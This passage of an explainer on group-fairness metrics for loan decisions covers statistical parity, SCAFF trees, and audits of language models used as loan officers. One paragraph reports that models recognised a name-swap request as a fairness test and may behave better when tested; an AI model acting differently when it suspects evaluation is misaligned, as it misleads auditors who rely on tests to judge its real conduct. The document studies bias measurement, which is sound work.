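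Suppose that in each group, 24 of the repayers the original tree approved had once been 40 days late. Under the 90-day definition, 85% of A's borrowers and 80.9% of B's repay, a difference of about 4 points. Under the 30-day definition, the rates are 80% and 70%, so the difference grows to 10 points and the lender looks further from sufficiency. The approval gap remains 25 points because no approval decisions have changed.

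The lender in this invented example has no repayment outcomes for the 300 people it refused. Judging by its records alone, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, A | 77.3% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Repayers approved, B | 49.7% | 100% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy | 58.6% | 88.6% | 76.6% |
| Approval gap | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |

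The lender's records therefore allow for a difference in how it treats repayers, of up to 50 points in A's favour or 23 points in B's. The lender can narrow this range by assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones, by buying data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or by approving a few people in leaf 3 at random and waiting to see whether they repay. It can calculate the approval gap without doing any of this.

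### Several classes

Statistical parity extends easily to more than two decisions. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) sets out the general problem with any number of classes and groups, though it goes on to study equal opportunity. For parity, the condition is

P(Ŷ = k | G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b)

for every label k and every pair of groups a and b. The shares within each group have to add up to 100%, so M labels and N groups give (M − 1) × (N − 1) separate conditions. The original tree has to meet one condition, and the lender with two interest rates has to meet two. A lender with five interest rates and four racial groups would have to meet 15, and some of these comparisons would involve only a few people.

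This version treats the labels only as names, so in the interest-rate example the difference is 40 points whether the two rates are 8% and 9% or 8% and 30%. Measuring how much more B pays requires assigning numbers to the results.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, favour a principle that compares benefits and harms directly. It requires people who are equally deserving to face the same distribution of benefit or harm, whatever their group. A lender could apply this to loans of different sizes and prices without first sorting them into classes, but it would have to decide how much each loan is worth to a borrower and what makes two applicants equally deserving. If the lender counted everyone as equally deserving and valued every approval at one and every denial at zero, the principle would reduce to ordinary statistical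 parity.

### Parity of whole score distributions

Another extension compares scores before the lender turns them into decisions. Ordinary parity depends on the threshold. In the original tree, there is no gap at a threshold of 0.3, a gap of 25 points at 0.5, and one of 30 points at 0.8. A lender that achieved parity this year could lose it next year just by becoming more cautious.

Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Tree Learning*, therefore ask for parity at every threshold at once. If Z is the score, the condition is

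P(Z ≤ t | G = a) = P(Z ≤ t | G = b) for every t,

which means that the groups have identical distributions of scores. They then rewrite this as a condition on rankings: a randomly chosen member of A should be as likely to score above a randomly chosen member of B as below. Their later paper calls the ranking condition strong demographic parity.

For the original tree, a random applicant from A scores higher than one from B 51% of the time, lower 17% of the time, and the same 32% of the time. The 34-point difference between the first two figures measures how far the scores are from strong parity. Statisticians usually report this as an AUC, which counts each tie as half a win and here equals 0.67. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to rank above the other.

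The two conditions are not equivalent, however. Identical score distributions guarantee an AUC of 0.5, but two groups can have an AUC of 0.5 without parity at a particular threshold. Suppose everyone in A scores 0.5, while half of B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. A random member of A then outscores a random member of B half the time, so the AUC is 0.5 and the ranking condition holds. But a lender with a threshold of 0.7 would approve nobody from A and half of B, and a lender with a threshold of 0.3 would approve everyone from A and half of B.

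### SCAFF

The ranking measure is still useful for building trees, because an algorithm can calculate it for every question it considers. Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2023), in *Fair tree classifier using strong demographic parity*, do this with a criterion they call SCAFF, short for Splitting Criterion AUC for Fairness. It gives each possible question the score

(1 − Θ) × |2 × AUC(Z, Y) − 1| − Θ × |2 × AUC(Z, G) − 1|.

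AUC(Z, Y) measures how well the answers separate repayers from defaulters, and AUC(Z, G) measures how well they separate the groups. The user sets Θ between 0, where only prediction counts, and 1, where only fairness counts. The algorithm divides the improvement from each question by a correction for the sizes of the two branches and picks the question with the best result. If every question would make matters worse, it stops splitting.

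With a single question and two branches, each AUC term reduces to a difference between two shares. In the running example, 61.2% of repayers and 16.3% of defaulters have healthy accounts, a difference of 0.449. So do 60% of A and 30% of B, a difference of 0.30. The account question therefore scores

(1 − Θ) × 0.449 − Θ × 0.30.

This is 0.449 when Θ is 0, about 0.07 when Θ is 0.5, and negative when Θ exceeds about 0.6. Above that, the algorithm would reject the account question and, unless it found a better one, put all 1,000 applicants in a single leaf.

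Pereira Barata and colleagues tested SCAFF on two large datasets, one for predicting people's incomes and the other for predicting whether a bank's customers will take out a term deposit. Neither records loan approvals. They averaged many trees, which usually predicts better than using one, and compared the results with those of Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy's three splitting criteria from 2010, combined with leaf relabelling. SCAFF gave better combinations of predictive performance and fairness, and let the user choose from a wider range of trade-offs. It also handled attributes with more than two groups, by comparing each group with everyone else and penalising the largest difference.

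As Θ varied, the ranking measure and the ordinary gap between groups at a particular threshold tended to move together at all nine thresholds tested. The relationship was weaker at the most lenient and the strictest thresholds, and for bank customers aged 21 or under, of whom each test set contained only about 17. The weaker relationship at the extreme thresholds fits the counterexample with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where the rankings balance overall but the extremes differ. A lender that approves only its best applicants, for a premium card for instance, should therefore check the gap at its own threshold before relying on the ranking measure.

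### What the extensions still need

Each of these versions replaces part of the original list of labels with something else. Parity over several classes still needs a list, but a longer one. Strong parity needs no threshold, but every applicant must have a score, and a higher score must mean the same thing in both groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an even more general definition, under which a model is fair to groups if some statistical measure of its results is nearly equal across them. Because the definition doesn't specify the measure, it can cover text as well as loans, but nobody can apply it without first choosing what to measure. Chu and colleagues found that this step was missing for text.

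Suppose the invented lender has a language model write each applicant a letter, and the letters to people in leaf 3 invite them to "talk to us about a smaller loan". The letters contain no label or score. An auditor could assign labels by searching for keywords, as *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) does with free-text descriptions of images, and then count as before. But *Position* (2026) warns that conclusions about the fairness of generative models depend heavily on the labelling procedure. Here, the auditor would find a gap of 25 points if those 300 invitations were classed as refusals and no gap if they were classed as offers.

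## Measuring group fairness when a language model writes text

A lender can use a language model in two ways that need different fairness tests. If the lender tells the model to answer only "approve" or "deny", each applicant gets a class label, as with an ordinary classifier, and an auditor can compute the approval gap between groups. If the model writes advice or an explanation, the auditor must first decide what to count or compare.

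### Language models as loan officers

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open language models the records of loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and measured the approval gap between men and women. They first had to turn each row of the tabular records into text, such as a list of fields and values or a sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan for 48 months. The format alone changed both the models' accuracy and the size of the gaps.

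Many of the gaps were zero, often because a model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Two dummy models, one that approved everybody and one that approved nobody, also had gaps of zero on all three datasets. When the records were given as plain fields and values, none of the ten language models predicted repayment as well as a logistic regression.

On the German Credit data, the largest gap for a language model was 13 percentage points, from a model with extra training on financial text. Random answers produced a gap of 15 points. The test set had only 200 people, so gaps of this size can easily be chance, and the file's sex code is unreliable.

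### The same application under another name

Azime and colleagues compared men with women who had different incomes and wanted different loans, as statistical parity requires. Most audits of language models instead submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's stated group, or a name that suggests it. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. Averaged over n applications, the effect of the change is

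(1/n) × Σ [Ŷ(xᵢ, a) − Ŷ(xᵢ, b)],

where Ŷ(xᵢ, a) is 1 if the model approves application i under a name from group a, and 0 if it refuses. Both groups therefore have exactly the same accounts and want exactly the same loans, which is seldom true of real applicants.

A name-swap test and a comparison of approval rates can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same lender is fair. Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 invented applications twice, once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B.

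| Lender | Approval gap among the actual applicants | All 1,000 under A names | All 1,000 under B names | Gap in the name swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 25 points | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 60-for-60 exchange | 0 | 59% | 80% | −21 points |

The tree passes the name-swap test because it does not use the applicant's group. The lender that made the 60-for-60 exchange fails because it approves all of the B applicants in leaf 2 but only half of the A applicants there, and a third of the B applicants in leaf 3 but none of the A applicants. A name swap therefore detects different treatment of identical applications, but does not show which groups get the loans. It is also a weaker test than counterfactual fairness, because it leaves the applicant's account unchanged even if belonging to B made the account weak.

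### Early results

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, 11 of them about finance. They posed each decision for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, making 9,450 questions. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Race and gender mostly had smaller effects when only a name indicated them. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discriminating, reduced the differences considerably.

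Tamkin and colleagues measured the model's probability of answering "yes" in log odds. An increase of 1.0 in log odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. If a lender always took the more likely answer, the second change would not alter any decisions. An effect in log odds therefore doesn't directly give the gap in approval rates.

The most detailed early audit of lending found the opposite pattern for race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, about the effect of a credit score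 120 points lower, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Among applicants with credit scores one standard deviation below average, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

These numbers come from applications that stated the applicant's race, which a lender would rarely tell its model. When only names signalled race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the difference in interest rates to 0.10 points. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the original prompt removed the approval gap but left a difference of 0.14 points in interest rates, which an auditor who looked only at approvals would have missed.

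Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models available in April 2024. Two from Meta approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for an approval gap, but both recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus was told to choose between two labels, yet it gave a usable answer to only 74% of requests about a Black applicant, compared with nearly all of those about a white applicant. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often. Counting its missing answers as denials would make that gap much larger.

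### Audits of newer models

More recent audits have mostly found small effects or none. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. They blocked every output except the two letters that stood for approval and denial, so the model could not refuse to answer. Its approval rates showed no bias towards either set of names.

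Where effects appear, they sometimes favour groups one might expect them to hurt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that sway a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning, and found that five models favoured women in a loan-approval task. The prompt still matters. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the interest rates that models recommended differed by the applicant's stated race, but generally by less when the prompt described the task more fully.

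The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending, it put 40 names on each of 12 invented credit files. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, approved or refused them one at a time, and ranked them in groups of four.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of these would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant. The models rated credit files under Black names 0.045 points higher than the same files under white names. An application's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any group. The first-listed applicant gained about a tenth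 of a place in the ranking.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. For a single application, they never gave that description in their own words, although they picked it much more often from a list of possible purposes. Recognition is therefore less of a concern in tests that use single applications, but the audit does not rule it out.

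The result comes from only 12 credit files, so it provides little evidence about unusual applicants. It also doesn't measure the approval gap among real applicants, who don't have identical files.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by requesting a missing payslip before it decides on a loan. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents treat groups differently. In lending, it tested two models on 12 profiles, with each profile shown under six sets of names that signalled race and sex. No difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

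The benchmark doesn't yet test full agents. In its most agent-like condition, the model may answer that it would request more information, but nobody supplies any, and every decision is a single call to the model. It remains unknown how an agent would treat applicants after gathering documents or exchanging messages with them.

Morla and colleagues also found an error that anyone comparing several groups can make. A language model may score the same application differently each time, so six scores will spread out even if the name has no effect. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. In an earlier draft of their paper, they divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial disparity. Almost all of that ratio came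 from comparing six scores with two. The remedy is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs.

### Written answers and word vectors

Some written answers contain a yes or a no. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), the models Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible for government benefits, although gender had no bearing on eligibility. An auditor can label such answers "eligible" or "not eligible" and compare the rates between groups. Advice on how to improve one's credit contains no yes or no to label, so researchers have looked for other measures.

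The oldest works with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses lie close together. Anthis and colleagues describe a well-known study from 2016 that used vectors trained on Google News. It subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction g, and measured how far each word w lies along it:

position = (w · g) / |g|.

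"Computer programmer" lay far towards the male end and "homemaker" far towards the female end.

Here the word's position takes the place of the class label. Because the position describes a word rather than a decision about an applicant, there are no approval rates to compare. Later work found that setting every occupation's position to zero doesn't remove the pattern, because words with similar stereotypes stay close to each other in the remaining dimensions. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit for testing language models, cites evidence that measures of a model's answers may be more reliable than measures of its vectors.

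### Scoring the tone

A second substitute is a classifier, a separate model that scores each answer's tone or toxicity, usually between 0 and 1. A cut-off turns the score into a label such as "friendly" or "unfriendly", and the auditor can compare rates between groups as before. Unlike a credit decision, which the lender makes, this label comes from the classifier and the cut-off.

Suppose the invented lender's model writes a letter to each of the 1,000 applicants, and a classifier scores how friendly the letters are.

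| Tone score | Letters to A | Letters to B | Share of A with this score or higher | Share of B with this score or higher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 120 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 120 | 160 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 120 | 80% | 100% | −20 points |
| 0.2 | 120 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Whether the lender satisfies parity can depend on the score a letter needs to count as friendly, even when the letters stay the same. With a cut-off of 0.5, 70% of each group gets a friendly letter, so the lender satisfies parity. With a cut-off of 0.8, the share is 20 percentage points higher for group A, and with a cut-off of 0.3, it is higher for group B.

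The approval gap also depends on a threshold, but the lender sets it, and it determines who gets a loan. The auditor sets the threshold for tone, which applicants never notice. Comparing the average scores, 0.65 for A and 0.63 for B, avoids this threshold but still depends on the classifier. LangFair offers four ready-made classifiers for toxicity alone and lets users supply their own.

Tone may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a letter can refuse a loan or explain exactly how to get one in either a courteous or a blunt tone. Language models seldom write anything offensive, so a toxicity score will be close to zero for almost every letter, whatever advice it contains.

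### Comparing meanings with FiSCo

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare the claims in a model's answers. Using their method, FiSCo, they ask the model the same question on behalf of people from two groups and test whether the answers differ more between the groups than within them. The method needs no list of favourable results, and the closest thing it has to a label is the set of claims in each answer.

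Suppose the lender's model advises ten people with male names and ten with female names on how to improve their chances of getting a loan. FiSCo then takes these steps:

1. A second language model splits each of the 20 answers into separate claims, such as "find a guarantor" or "ask for a smaller loan".
2. For each pair of answers, it checks every claim against the other answer, which may support it, contradict it or do neither.
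3. The similarity of the two answers is a weighted share of these results.
4. A statistical test compares the similarities between the groups with those within the groups.

If E claims are supported, C contradicted and N neither, the similarity is

S = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C).

In the main version, α is 1 and the other two weights are zero, so S is the share of claims that the other answer supports. If one answer makes four claims and the other five, and six of the nine have support, S is 6/9, or 0.67. With these weights, a contradiction counts no worse than an omission. If one answer advises finding a guarantor, that claim counts as unsupported whether the other answer advises against it or never mentions guarantors.

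With ten answers per group, there are 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of similarities to have different variances, divides the difference between their averages by its standard error:

t = (average between − average within) / √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/90),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If similarity averages 0.60 between the groups and 0.66 within them, and both standard deviations are 0.15, t is about −2.8. That is beyond the conventional threshold of about 2 in either direction, so FiSCo would flag the question as biased.

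The test treats the 190 similarities as independent, although they come from only 20 answers, so its 5% error rate is approximate. Shuffling the group names among the 20 answers many times and recomputing the difference each time would avoid this assumption.

Xu and colleagues tested the similarity measure against people's judgements of which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third. The measure matched those judgements in 80% of 383 cases, compared with 77% for the best older measure. They then tested whether the whole method, FiSCo, could tell groups apart on 82 questions. It matched the known answer 70% of the time, compared with 67% for a measure that counts shared word sequences and 51% for a toxicity score.

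That second test was easier than finding real bias. To create a known difference between men and women, Xu and colleagues gave the two groups different career backgrounds. One example compared a recent graduate with a middle-aged man who had more than ten years' experience, and good advice for those two people should differ. The test shows that FiSCo can often detect such a difference, but it is weaker evidence that FiSCo can detect a subtle one caused by a name.

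Finally, they applied FiSCo to nine models, using questions on 70 everyday and workplace topics. For four of the models, the table gives the share of questions on which FiSCo detected a significant difference.

| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |

At a 5% significance level, about 5% of questions should be flagged by chance, so the gender result for Claude 3 Sonnet is not evidence of bias. Xu and colleagues recommend larger models, but Llama 3 70B did worse on age and race than the 8B version. All nine models are now several generations old.

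FiSCo also doesn't measure which group got the better advice. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit comparing written advice across different names, discusses a hypothetical model that gives racial minorities more cautious investment advice. If members of those groups have less money to fall back on, they might do better with that advice than with the advice everyone else gets. A model that gave everyone equally bad advice would pass FiSCo's test.

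Like a name swap, FiSCo compares what a model writes for people who are otherwise the same. A model whose letters never vary with the name could therefore pass, even if the lender approves 80% of group A and 55% of group B.

### The case against a generally fair model

Anthis and colleagues argue that better measures would not solve the problem, because no general-purpose language model can be fair in every context. Their argument has five premises:

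1. A group fairness criterion applies to a particular population, such as one lender's applicants.
2. No useful rule satisfies such a criterion in every population.
3. A general-purpose model serves many populations and tasks, and the text it learned from doesn't single out any one of them.
4. Different tasks need different information about people. A lender may want its model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant.
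5. Developers cannot yet remove such information for one task while keeping it intact for the others, and removing it for all of them would leave a model of little use.

For statistical parity, the second premise is easy to verify. If a rule approves some applications and refuses others, there could be a population in which everyone in A submits an application it approves and everyone in B submits one it refuses. Smaller changes in the population can also break parity. The tree that checks for guarantors approves 80% of each group among the invented applicants. If only 100 of B's applicants with weak accounts had a guarantor, instead of 200, it would approve only 55% of B.

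But this is just as true of a decision tree, and lenders can still test their trees. A language model differs because it serves many more populations at once, most of them unknown to its developer. The premise rules out certifying that the model itself is fair wherever anyone uses it.

The fifth premise is the weakest because it depends on current methods. A user can change how a model treats information in one task without retraining it, as Bowen and colleagues did by adding one sentence. That worked for approvals but only partly for interest rates, so it is less precise than the argument requires. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models might eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in context. They also concede that they have not proved their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulty.

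### Testing one deployment

A bank can still test its own use of a model, and Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests. The bank knows its prompts, its applicants and the decisions that follow. LangFair, a tool from a team at the US company CVS Health, supports this kind of testing. Users supply prompts from their own application instead of a standard set, because the prompt strongly affects how a model behaves.

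To assess generated text, LangFair first searches the prompts for words that name a protected group. If it finds any, it swaps them for words that name another group, collects the model's answers to both versions and compares their sentiment and wording. It also scores answers for toxicity and stereotypes. For a model that chooses among labels, it can compare how often each group gets the favourable label, as a difference or a ratio. If the user can say which group each applicant belongs to, this comparison is an ordinary test of statistical parity.

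The invented lender's prompts mention accounts and loan lengths but never the group, so LangFair's automatic procedure for text would skip the swapped comparison. Polite letters would pass the toxicity check. Only the test for labels, applied to the decisions behind the letters, would detect the 25-point gap.

The test also has to cover the whole process, because fairness in each part doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Suppose a loan requires approval from two models, one that checks documents and one that assesses risk, and each would pass 80% of each group. If the models reject the same 120 of the 600 applicants in A but two separate sets of 80 from the 400 applicants in B, the lender approves 80% of A and only 60% of B.
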